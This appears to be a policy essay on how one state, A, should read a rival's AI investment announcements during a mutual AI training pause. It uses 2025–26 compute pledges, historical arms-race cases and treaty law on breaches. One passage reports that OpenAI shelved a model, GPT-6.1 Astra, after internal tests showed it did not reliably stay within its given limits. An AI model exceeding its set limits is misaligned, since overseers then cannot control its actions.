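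These forecasts are easier to get right than Stargate's because they cover one year, the companies pay for much of the spending out of their own earnings, and the equipment has often been ordered before the forecast is published. But the forecasts' good record also comes from a boom period. In October 2022, Meta forecast spending of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023, then cut the forecast several times and spent about $28 billion.

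Higher spending does not always mean more computing power, because chips and construction have become more expensive and Amazon's total includes warehouses. The forecasts also don't separate spending on training from spending on serving customers, so the announcements A could trust most would do little to help it judge whether B meant to break the pause.

Amazon has also built faster than Stargate, with much less publicity. Around the time that Crusoe broke ground in Abilene, Amazon began an 18-building campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. According to Cleanview's satellite analysis, the campus passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026 and had five times Stargate's capacity at the time. Epoch AI also ranks it above Abilene on IT power, and ranks Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, above both, although Stargate had the largest launch of the three.

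### Government-backed pledges

The European Commission launched InvestAI in February 2025 to "mobilise" 200 billion euros, including 20 billion for very large shared computing centres it calls gigafactories. Most of the 200 billion was private money that investors had pledged separately. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building gigafactories.

At the same Paris summit, President Macron announced 109 billion euros of mostly private investment in French AI. One of the largest projects to follow, a campus of up to 1.4 gigawatts outside Paris, was scheduled to begin construction in the second half of 2026 and open in 2028. The fact that it has no capacity running yet therefore doesn't mean it is behind schedule.

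In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

China's cabinet issued a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), the economic goals for 2030 are a $100 billion AI industry and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. The state has since set up an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups.

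| Announcement | Sum or target | Deadline | Contracted | Operating by late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, January 2025 | $500bn; over 9 GW in the US | Early 2029 | 6 GW with Oracle; rest not known | 824 MW of IT power at Abilene (estimate); other sites not known | Epoch AI; 金融界 |
| OpenAI's US capacity goal | 10 GW | 2029 | 10 GW, by OpenAI's count | Total not known | The Decoder |
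| OpenAI's compute spending, November 2025 | $1.4tn; since revised to between $600bn and $856bn | Eight years; revised totals to 2030 | $138bn with Amazon; total not known | Total not known | Futurism; Stan; 金融界 |
| Four US firms' plans for 2025 | About $320bn | One year | About $410bn spent | AI share not known | Company results; Tom's Hardware |
| The same firms' plans for 2026 | About $725bn, later raised | End of 2026 | Not known | AI share not known | Tom's Hardware |
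| InvestAI, February 2025 | €200bn | None for the whole sum | Not known | Not known | European Commission |
| French pledges, February 2025 | €109bn | Varies by project | Not known | Not known | French government |
| Stargate UAE, May 2025 | 1 GW | First 200 MW in 2026 | Not known | Not known | OpenAI |
| China's AI plan, July 2017 | World leadership; $100bn industry | 2030 | $8.2bn start-up fund; amount invested not known | Not known | RAND |

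A cannot calculate a success rate from this table. The table contains announcements large enough to make the news and leaves out the many smaller ones that companies carried out or dropped without much notice. Most of the deadlines are still to come, and a site marked "Not known" may be either a finished building or an empty field.

None of those who announced these plans was under a pause, either. They wanted computers partly to train better models, and some might have cancelled if a treaty had forbidden such training. Others would have built just as much to serve customers. A state that meant to cheat would have had an extra reason to finish building.

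### Laboratory roadmaps

In October 2025 Altman published two of OpenAI's internal goals: an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might fail completely.

On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's report on the announcement noted that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed human intervention. OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and judged the result, so a rival would have had to take its word. Still, a rival that had dismissed the roadmap as publicity would have been wrong to expect nothing by September. The 2028 goal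 is much more ambitious, and success with the intern is only weak evidence that OpenAI will reach it.

Other plans slipped, mostly by weeks. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Data centre delays usually last months, so A would have far less time to observe a laboratory's delay and draw conclusions from it than it would with a data centre's.

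OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was more drastic. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model's planned October release because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. The model already existed, even though a count of product announcements would list it as a failed plan. If a reciprocal pause had been in force, OpenAI would have done the covered training before it cancelled the release, and A would have been badly misled if it had taken the missing release as a sign of restraint.

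### What the July 2025 plans promised

In late July 2025 the United States and China published national AI documents within days of each other. Dodge and Hochberg reasonably call both "formal statements of intent", but the intentions have little to do with training frontier models.

The US plan, *Winning the Race*, lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies. The Trump administration told them to speed up permits for data centres and power plants, remove regulations that slow AI development, promote exports of American AI and test frontier models for national-security risks. The plan does not fund a government training run, or set a date or an amount of computation for a new model. The administration left those decisions to companies, which were training frontier models anyway. Dodge and Hochberg found only two mentions of China in the document.

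China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai, was aimed at other governments. It proposed cooperation on technology and regulation but set no target for a Chinese frontier model. Li also proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization.

China's domestic plans come closer to a promise to build. In its five-year plan published in March 2026, the government pledged to build "hyper-scale" computing clusters with cheap, abundant electricity, according to CNA's *China's new five-year plan calls for AI throughout its economy, tech breakthroughs*. Such clusters could train frontier models. Most of the plan's other AI measures concern use, such as putting robots to work where labour is short. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise describes Chinese officials as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

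Neither government would have breached the pledge between A and B by carrying out its July 2025 plan. The American plan would have made a later breach quicker by getting permits and power in place.

### Are Chinese ambitions mistaken for achievements?

In March 2026 China's state planning body claimed that the country "now leads the world" in AI research, development and application. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, argued in December that American observers accept claims like this too easily. She wrote that they mistake "ambitions as achievements", often because they read central government documents as descriptions of what China can already do. Two related mistakes are treating resources as useful capabilities and treating a few striking examples as typical.

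She criticises what she calls the "but China" argument, which treats any supposed Chinese advantage as a reason for the United States not to slow down. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power cannot replace the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories lack. Beijing treats data as a strategic asset, but the Chinese industry that prepares specialised training data is at a very early stage, and laboratories there still buy such data. On talent, she cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

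The data example best fits her point about ambitions. Electricity and talent are real resources, but she thinks observers exaggerate their importance. A would make the same mistake if it treated B's new power plant as a trained model.

People at Chinese laboratories agree with her about chips. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Yao Shunyu of Tencent named chip production, especially lithography, as a main bottleneck. Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. RAND rates state support more highly. It found waste in how officials allocated chips, but still expected industrial policy to speed up Chinese AI and keep China at least a close second.

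China has often met its plans early in other fields. In 2020 President Xi promised 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030, and China reached that in mid-2024. The 2017 AI plan also looks successful by official figures. Its goal for 2030 was a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan, and in January 2026 the industry ministry estimated that the total had already passed 1.2 trillion. That number depends heavily on which companies the ministry counts, and revenue is a poor measure of progress on frontier models. China did much worse on its chip target. It aimed to make 70 per cent of the chips it used by 2025, but the research company TechInsights put the share at about 23 per cent in 2023.

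China seems to deliver on its plans when it controls what it needs, as with solar panels, and to struggle when it depends on foreign equipment, as with advanced chips. Frontier training needs those chips, so Qian's scepticism about it is reasonable for now, but would be much less so if China learned to make them. There is little reason to extend that scepticism to the construction of data centres. CNA's *China is betting on bigger tech hubs for growth* reports that analysts' main worry about the planned AI hubs is that local governments will build more than is needed.

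A government that looked only at announced plans would also have missed DeepSeek. The Chinese company had made no pledge comparable to Stargate's before it released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day before the Stargate launch. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by roughly 589 billion dollars in a single day.

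## How did rivals respond to announced arms programmes in the past?

Nobody has had to decide whether an announcement should end an AI pause, but arms rivals have faced similar decisions. In some cases historians can now compare what a government feared with what its rival was building. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is the closest match to the pause between A and B because it was a mutual halt that no treaty required. In the other three cases, a government had to decide whether what a rival had announced, or refused to announce, was a reason to build more weapons. Those three cases show how well governments read such signs, but provide less evidence about how a pause ends.

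### Germany's naval law and Britain's eight battleships

Germany announced its battleship plans in law. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy office, had persuaded the Reichstag to fix the size of the fleet years in advance. In 1908 the Reichstag passed an amendment that cut a battleship's service life from 25 years to 20. Old ships would need replacing sooner, so Germany would start four large ships a year instead of three until 1911, then two a year.

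The new ships were dreadnoughts, named after a British battleship of 1906 that had made all earlier ones obsolete. (The counts below include battlecruisers, which were faster and had thinner armour.) Britain had many more of the older battleships, but these now mattered much less. It was building dreadnoughts slowly. In 1907 its Liberal government had offered to drop one of three planned ships if the Hague peace conference agreed to limit armaments. The conference did not agree to this, but Britain still ordered only two large ships in 1908.

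That autumn the Admiralty learned that German shipyards had received contracts for two of the 1909 ships before the Reichstag had approved the money. It also believed that Krupp, the German arms manufacturer, had greatly enlarged its works for heavy guns and their mountings, which took longer to make than most other parts of a battleship. Some of this information came from H. H. Mulliner, head of a Coventry arms company that wanted naval orders. Britain therefore had evidence of signed contracts as well as Germany's stated plans.

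The Admiralty concluded that Germany could build faster than the law required. Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, warned that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and his admirals thought 21 possible. Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee in March 1909 that Germany would have 13, and not until the autumn of 1912.

McKenna wanted six new ships, but his cabinet colleagues David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill would accept only four. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, settled the argument by ordering four at once and taking power to order four more if necessary. Conservatives campaigned on the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait". In July the government ordered the second four, which McKenna by then justified mainly by the dreadnoughts that Austria-Hungary and Italy planned to build.

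| Date | British forecast | Tirpitz's figure | German dreadnoughts in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1912 | 17, possibly 21 | None given | 9 |
| Autumn 1912 | None given | 13 | 13 |

Germany did not have 17 ships until August 1913. It had ordered all 17 under its published programmes up to 1910, so a forecast based on those programmes would have been quite accurate. The Admiralty went wrong by assuming that Germany would use all its spare capacity to build faster. Tirpitz said he had placed the two early contracts to stop the shipyards from pushing up prices, which fits with what Germany later built.

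The scare's forecast for 1912 proved wrong, but it is harder to say whether Britain was wrong to build the ships. Churchill later wrote that he and Lloyd George had been right about the numbers but wrong about the larger danger. When war came in 1914, Britain's lead in dreadnoughts was small enough that its admirals would have been reluctant to give up four of them.

Historians disagree about why Britain became alarmed. One view emphasises Mulliner's lobbying and the Conservatives' search for an issue. Matthew Seligmann, working from naval intelligence records, argued that the Admiralty had serious evidence and was not just giving in to a newspaper panic. Historians also dispute Germany's motives. Tirpitz's "risk theory" was that a strong enough German fleet would make Britain avoid a confrontation. Volker Berghahn argued that Tirpitz wanted to challenge British naval supremacy and strengthen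 Germany's monarchy against its parliament. The published building plan would have been the same on either account.

### Japan's hidden battleships

In the 1930s Japan alarmed its rivals by refusing to announce its naval building plans. The United States, Britain and France had agreed in the London Naval Treaty of 1936 that no battleship would exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty's text, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps), also required each party to tell the others its building programme every year, and to report each ship's tonnage, dimensions and guns at least four months before laying the keel. Among these three countries, announcing a plan was therefore a way to reassure the others.

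Japan had walked out of the conference that produced the 1936 London Naval Treaty and had not joined it, and the older treaties limiting its navy expired at the end of that year. In a December telegram, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Grew (1936) reported that Japan's navy minister meant to keep his building plans secret, arguing that publishing them would draw the country into a naval race it couldn't afford. Foreign naval attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might build ships of 50,000 tons. The British ambassador had told Grew in confidence that the Japanese were testing 18-inch guns, but the American attaché had no direct information on this. Grew suggested asking Japan frankly what it intended, once Washington judged the moment right.

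More than a year later, on 5 February 1938, the three governments jointly told Japan that they would resume their "liberty of action" unless it gave explicit assurances that it was not building oversized ships. Hansard (1938), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, justified the request by citing "persistent and cumulative reports" but did not claim to have proof.

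Japan refused a week later. The Japanese government replied that withholding information did not show that it was building such ships, according to Press Association's *Details Refused*. It called the request unfair because Japan had not signed the treaty, and said it wanted to discuss the number of ships before their size. It warned that if the others built more, it would have to change its own plans to match.

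The Spectator's *Japan and Bigger Battleships* accepted that Japan was within its rights but predicted a spiral in which Britain and America would assume the worst and lay down larger ships, forcing Japan to do the same even if it had never seriously meant to. Semi-official hints from Tokyo suggested that Japan had never seriously meant to build them, but those hints were false. The argument was sensible given what the public knew, and it closely resembles the case against resuming over B's 300-billion-dollar pledge.

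Some officials still hoped for a private settlement. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reports that the Japanese ambassador in London had asked which assurances would be enough. The Foreign Office wanted Japan to state that it had not built oversized ships, was not building them and had no present intention of doing so during the life of the treaty. It also wanted maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and a warning if anything changed. The figures could remain confidential, and Japan could receive similar information in return. The British did not expect this to work, and it didn't. At the same meeting, a French diplomat said his government could not establish with certainty that Japan had begun an oversized ship.

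That was awkward, because the treaty had two escape clauses and the more useful one depended on what Japan had done. Moffat, in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*, set out the choice:

- Article 25 applied if a country outside the treaty had authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship. It would lift the size limits for as long as the treaty lasted.
- Article 26 applied if a change of circumstances materially affected a party's security. It would cover only the current year's building programme.

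The US Navy wanted to use Article 25. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the London conference, objected that the United States could not certify that Japan had done any of the things the article listed. Secretary of State Hull shared his doubts. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, dated 8 March, Hull (1938) conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He argued instead that Japan's refusal to give information affected American security.

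The three governments used Article 25 anyway. The navy minister, Duff Cooper, told the Commons on 30 June that they had raised the limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000 (Hansard, 1938). They left the maximum gun size at 16 inches. Britain had wanted a lower tonnage and promised not to exceed 40,000 for the time being. The parties had therefore responded to Japan without giving up on limits altogether.

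By the time they asked their question, the first ship had been under construction for three months. Workers had laid the keel of the *Yamato* at Kure in November 1937, and work on her sister ship, the *Musashi*, began at Nagasaki in March 1938, the month of Hull's telegram. Each would displace about 64,000 tons and carry 18.1-inch guns. The navy hid part of the cost in its budget under destroyers that did not exist, and built a warehouse in Nagasaki to block the view from the American consulate. A navy spokesman once denied that Japan was building ships "of 40,000 or 45,000 tons", which was literally true because the ships were larger.

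The alarm was justified, since the ships were real and larger than the request of February 1938 had implied. As late as December 1944, US naval intelligence still listed the *Yamato* at 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns. But this was only partly a missed advance, because a battleship took about four years to build, which left the three powers time to respond, and aircraft carriers mattered more by the time the Japanese ships were ready. The naval historian Malcolm Muir argued that American designers didn't know what Japan was building and so had measured their new ships against the wrong rivals.

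Japan officially justified its secrecy by saying that a smaller navy could not safely reveal its plans. The attachés in Tokyo suspected that Japan wanted ships powerful enough to make up for having fewer of them. Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, emphasised a struggle within it, in which opponents of arms limits defeated the officers who favoured them. If he is right, a more tactful question in 1938 would probably have changed little.

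### The nuclear test moratorium

On 31 October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on a ban on nuclear tests. The two Western powers suspended testing for a year as the talks opened, on condition that the Soviet Union did so too. There were no inspectors. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped. President Eisenhower said these tests had released the United States from its offer, but that it would not resume testing for the time being, and the moratorium survived.

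The nuclear test moratorium also survived Eisenhower's announcement, on 29 December 1959, that the American suspension would expire two days later. Talks were stuck on how to detect underground explosions, and he said the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice before it did. Few national AI plans would threaten a pause as directly, since Eisenhower was claiming the right to do exactly what the moratorium ruled out.

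The Soviet government had already said in August 1959 that it would not resume nuclear testing unless the Western powers did. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, repeated the promise after Eisenhower's statement. In the terms of the pledge between A and B, the Soviet trigger was a Western explosion, not a statement that a country was free to carry one out. If Moscow had resumed testing at once, it would have been reacting to a false alarm, because the United States carried out no ordinary weapons test for the next 20 months.

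During the moratorium, starting in early 1960, the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos ran about three dozen experiments with nuclear yields below that of a kilogram of TNT. Eisenhower's administration regarded them as research on preventing accidents, not as tests. The Soviet Union had no say in that definition and no way to check that the experiments met it. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Soviet negotiators complained that a member of the Western alliance was testing while the Soviet Union held back.

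By the summer of 1961, President Kennedy's military chiefs were pressing him to resume nuclear testing. He asked a group of scientists led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky to study the question. They reported in August that the Soviet Union could have tested in secret but that there was no proof it had, and they saw no urgent need for American tests. On 16 August the Air Force shut down the unit that had supported its atmospheric tests, as it had little left to do.

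Two weeks later, on 31 August, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. It blamed Western threats over Germany, the French tests, and American preparations for underground tests, which it said the United States was only waiting for a pretext to begin. It exploded the first bomb the next day. The Soviet Union carried out 57 tests in 1961, including one of about 50 megatons on 30 October, the largest man-made explosion up to that time.

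#### How long had the Soviet Union been preparing?

The best-documented date in the Soviet decision to resume nuclear testing is 10 July 1961. In his memoirs Andrei Sakharov, a leading Soviet weapons designer, describes a meeting that day at which Khrushchev told nuclear scientists that tests would resume in the autumn. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that this would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The political decision was therefore made at least seven weeks before the first explosion.

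Some of the technical work must have started earlier. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who advised the government on testing, argued in early 1962 that the Soviet Union had probably begun specific preparations by March 1961, when the Geneva talks reopened. Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov, who worked on the 50-megaton bomb, wrote that its designers built it in the weeks after the July meeting, but that the specially adapted aircraft came from a 1950s project. So the preparations lasted at least seven weeks and probably about six months, and some of the equipment was older. The seven-week minimum is better supported, because Sakharov attended the July meeting, whereas Bethe inferred his date from the size of the test series.

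The announcement gave the rest of the world about one day's notice, though there had been an earlier private warning. In late July, Khrushchev told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that Soviet scientists were pressing him to let them test a 100-megaton bomb. Khrushchev had already given the order by then. He boasted so often that McCloy could not have known this boast described a real plan.

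#### How the United States responded

Kennedy resumed nuclear testing only after the third Soviet test. On 3 September, he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that would not require inspections, because other countries could detect such explosions from a distance. Khrushchev rejected it. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later.

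Atmospheric tests took much longer to arrange because the United States had let its ships, aircraft and instruments disperse. It did not carry one out until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet announcement. It spent part of that time deciding whether to test at all. The rest was restart delay, the time between deciding to resume and working at full speed again.

This case comes close to a missed advance, but the United States could still respond, and it had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. In March 1962 Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet tests had not given Moscow superiority, but that another series without an American reply might. He also said the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, and the US government set up a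 programme to stay ready to resume them if the treaty collapsed.

Sakharov thought Khrushchev resumed testing for political reasons. The Berlin Wall went up in August 1961, and huge explosions were a way to frighten the West during the dispute over the city. Soviet weapons designers had also built up a stock of untested warheads for a new generation of missiles, and some historians give more weight to this, or to the American missile build-up that Kennedy had begun that spring. If Berlin was the main cause, the moratorium ended because of a dispute that had little to do with nuclear testing, and a better-worded trigger would not have saved it.

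### Khrushchev's missiles

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket. In January 1959 Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union had organised serial production of intercontinental missiles. That November he told journalists that one factory he had visited had made 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year.

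American officials knew that the rocket worked, because Sputnik had orbited over their heads. They knew far less about how many the Soviet Union had deployed. Radar in Turkey tracked only a handful of test flights in 1958, which some analysts read as a sign of technical trouble and others as a sign that testing was nearly complete. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. In November 1957 the Gaither committee, a panel that Eisenhower had asked to study civil defence, produced an alarming report on Soviet missiles. The estimates of the US intelligence agencies then changed as follows:

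| Estimate issued | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by the middle of 1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in the middle of 1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |
| Actual number, September 1961 | 4 launchers, not counting the test range |

The August 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could build if the government wanted it to, and was probably correct. But the rocket was a poor weapon. It was enormous, took hours to prepare for launch and needed a huge, exposed launch site, so Soviet leaders deployed very few and waited for a better design. The British Admiralty had made a similar mistake about Krupp when it assumed that Germany would use all its capacity.

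Eisenhower doubted that there was a "missile gap" and resisted demands for a much larger build-up, although he sped up some missile programmes. He could not explain his confidence without revealing the U-2 flights. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House publicly disowned the remark. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to produce land-based missiles twice as fast.

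By September 1961, photographs from the new Corona satellites had shown how few intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had. The American build-up continued, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles. McNamara said that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. His explanation is incomplete, since he and Kennedy chose much of that force after they had the satellite evidence. Pressure from the Air Force and Congress also contributed.

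The missile gap was a false alarm about the number of Soviet missiles, and its consequences are hard to separate from the rest of the Cold War. Many historians think Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because the United States was by then so far ahead in long-range ones. Others emphasise his wish to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

Accounts also differ on why Khrushchev exaggerated. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, in a 1966 study, described a deliberate deception meant to win concessions, above all over Berlin. Khrushchev's son Sergei, a missile engineer, remembered the boasts as a way to discourage an American attack while the Soviet Union was weak. Khrushchev also wanted to cut spending on the army, and the cuts were easier to defend if people believed he had plenty of missiles. Historians still argue about how much Kennedy had learned from intelligence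 briefings before the election.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the rival announced | What it was building | Reaction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1908–1912 | Four large ships a year until 1911 | The announced ships, at roughly the announced speed | Britain ordered eight ships instead of four or six | False alarm about speed |
| Japan, 1936–1938 | Nothing; it refused to give assurances | Two ships of 64,000 tons | Three powers raised their limit to 45,000 tons | Right to suspect, wrong about size |
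| United States, December 1959 | Freedom to resume tests | No ordinary weapons test for 20 months | The Soviet Union kept its suspension | None at the time |
| Soviet Union, August 1961 | Resumption, one day ahead | A series of 57 tests | US underground tests in two weeks, atmospheric tests in eight months | Late, but not too late to respond |
| Soviet Union, 1957–1961 | Mass production of missiles | 4 launchers by September 1961 | Larger US missile programmes | False alarm about numbers |

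The two programmes that caught rivals most unprepared were the ones that governments hid. Japan did not announce the *Yamato*, and the Soviet Union announced its test series only when the first bomb was ready. Until then it had said publicly that it would not be the first to resume testing. Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which the most dangerous states sound conciliatory, fits the test series better than it fits Khrushchev's missile claims, where the loudest boasts were made from a position of weakness. A government that reacted only to announcements would have prepared for the missiles but not for the tests.

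In both false alarms, analysts mistook a rival's real capacity to build for a plan to build. The Admiralty's and the American intelligence agencies' estimates were much closer to the upper limit of what their rivals could build than to what those rivals went on to build. The equivalent today would be to count the chips in B's new data centres, work out how many frontier models they could train, and treat the answer as a forecast. The calculation is still worth doing, because it sets an upper limit on what B can do.

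Better observation eventually corrected most of these mistakes. Countries could count launch sites in satellite images and collect the radioactive debris from nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. Navies could watch a battleship go to sea, although with the *Yamato* this came far too late to matter. A training run produces no debris, and satellite images do not show what a data centre's chips are doing. A would therefore have a harder task than Kennedy, who knew within hours in 1961 that the Soviet Union had tested a nuclear weapon.

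Overreacting also had different consequences. Britain in 1909 and the United States in 1961 were already building weapons, so their false alarms added to a race that had begun. If A resumed because of B's investment pledge, it would restart a race. Only the moratorium put governments in that position, and both sides let clear provocations pass before it ended. The United States did not resume testing after the Soviet explosions of November 1958, and the Soviet Union did not resume after Eisenhower's statement of December 1959. Their restraint brought nearly three years without a test by any of the three powers, but it left the United States unready when testing resumed.

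Four cases cannot show how often announced programmes turn out to be real. They are famous partly because somebody was badly surprised or frightened, and historians write far less about plans that a rival ignored without harm. A different selection could easily have included more false alarms or more missed advances.

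## May a party act on a breach that has only been announced?

Suppose B, which has kept the pause so far, announces a giant AI training centre that will open in a year. B does not say which models it will train there. A suspects that B will use the centre to break the pause, and wants to end its own pause before the centre opens.

Courts have ruled on similar disputes between states and between businesses, though never about AI. Under treaty law, A would usually have to wait until the breach happens. Contract law lets an injured party act sooner if the other side has clearly refused to perform, and American sales law adds a right to demand reassurance when the refusal is unclear. Many arms treaties also have an exit clause that lets a state leave without accusing anyone of a breach.

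### Material breach of a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the general rules on how treaties operate and end. Under its Article 60, a "material breach" by one party to a two-party treaty entitles the other to terminate the treaty, or to suspend all or part of it. A party commits a material breach if it does either of these things:

- It repudiates the treaty in a way that the Convention does not permit.
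- It violates a provision that is essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

If the pause between A and B were a treaty, a covered training run would be a material breach, because the treaty exists to prevent such runs. Filing a chip inventory a week late presumably would not be. A would probably suspend the treaty rather than terminate it, since A could then train while B trained and stop again if B stopped.

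In a treaty with three or more parties, one state normally can't end the treaty for everybody. But it may suspend its own obligations if a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others. The Convention's drafters had disarmament treaties in mind, and the rule would probably also cover a pause among several AI powers.

Article 60 does not say when preparations become a violation. That question decided a dispute over a dam.

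### The dam on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube and run it together. Hungary stopped most of its share of the work in 1989, mainly because it feared environmental damage. By then Czechoslovakia had invested heavily in the power plant at Gabčíkovo. It drew up an alternative called Variant C, which it could complete without Hungary by diverting the river on its own territory.

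| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 1989 | Czechoslovakia warns that it will start a substitute project if Hungary does not return to work |
| July 1991 | The Slovak prime minister tells Hungary of the decision to go ahead |
| November 1991 | Construction of Variant C begins |
| 23 April 1992 | Czechoslovakia refuses to suspend work, but says the two sides can still settle before it dams the river in October |
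| 19 May 1992 | Hungary gives notice that it is terminating the treaty from 25 May |
| 23 October 1992 | Czechoslovakia starts closing the riverbed, and soon diverts 80 to 90 per cent of the water |

Czechoslovakia split up at the end of 1992, and Slovakia inherited the dispute. Hungary argued that planning, building and operating Variant C were all material breaches. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997), the judges agreed only about operating it, holding that Czechoslovakia violated the treaty only when it diverted the water. They wrote that wrongful acts often follow "preparatory actions which are not to be confused with the act or offence itself". Until October 1992, Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned the works if the two governments had reached an agreement.

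The judges found Hungary's notice in May "premature" because no "breach of the Treaty by Czechoslovakia had yet taken place". They added that Hungary had allowed only six days between giving notice and the treaty's intended end, and that it had suffered no injury from Czechoslovakia's acts by either date. They voted 9 to 6 that Czechoslovakia was entitled to start building, and 11 to 4 that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty.

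Hungary had much better evidence than A would have. Czechoslovakia had issued a permit, begun construction, refused in writing to stop, and named the month when it would dam the river. The works were mainly meant to divert the Danube, whereas B could use a data centre to serve old models to customers.

The judges' second reason for rejecting the notice should worry A more. Czechoslovakia had turned to Variant C because Hungary had broken the treaty first, so Hungary had "prejudiced its right to terminate the Treaty". That would have been true even if Czechoslovakia had already been in breach by May. Suppose A resumes when it hears about the training centre, and B starts a covered run there a year later. B could say that A had broken the pause first, and A could not easily use B's run to justify resuming.

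Hungary's other arguments would not help A much either. Hungary claimed that environmental necessity justified ending the treaty, but the judges held that necessity can at most excuse a state from performing a treaty while the emergency lasts. It also claimed that circumstances had fundamentally changed. A state can rely on such a change only in exceptional cases, and only if the parties did not foresee it. A would find it hard to argue that the parties had not foreseen a rival building more data centres.

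A might instead call its resumption a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits in response to another state's wrongdoing. But the wrongdoing has to come first, and the response must be proportionate. Slovakia argued that the diversion was a countermeasure, but the judges rejected this because the diversion was not proportionate.

The distinction between preparing and breaching would protect A as well as B. A could order chips, build its own training centre and keep its engineers ready without breaking the pause, as long as it did not start a covered run.

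### The judges who disagreed

Stephen Schwebel, the Court's president, regarded building Variant C as inseparable from operating it, and thought the breach was already "in train" when Hungary gave notice. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Fleischhauer* further argues that the duty to perform treaties in good faith forbids construction designed to frustrate a treaty's purpose, even on a state's own land.

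Fleischhauer treated everything from November 1991 to October 1992 as one continuing wrong, because by the time construction began neither government was going to change its mind. Hungary's parliament had told its government to negotiate an end to the treaty. Czechoslovakia kept saying that it would accept only a solution that put the Gabčíkovo plant into operation.

He also argued that Hungary should have won even if the breach came only in October. Everybody had expected the damming, it happened, and nothing else had changed. He called it "an extraordinary formalism" to ignore the notice because it had arrived five months early. He would have let the notice take effect on the day Czechoslovakia began closing the river.

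The majority's rule sets a date everyone can identify and leaves the builder a reason to negotiate until the last day. Fleischhauer's first argument requires a court to decide whether a government has irrevocably made up its mind, which was hard even for a dam with one main use. That argument would help A only if B had made clear that it wanted the centre for covered training and that no concession would stop it. His second argument is easier for A to use. A could announce now that it will resume on the day B starts a covered run, so it would not lose time then on a new notice.

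A treaty can also make construction itself a breach. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edges of each country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites detected a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a violation years before the radar could have worked, but stayed in the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

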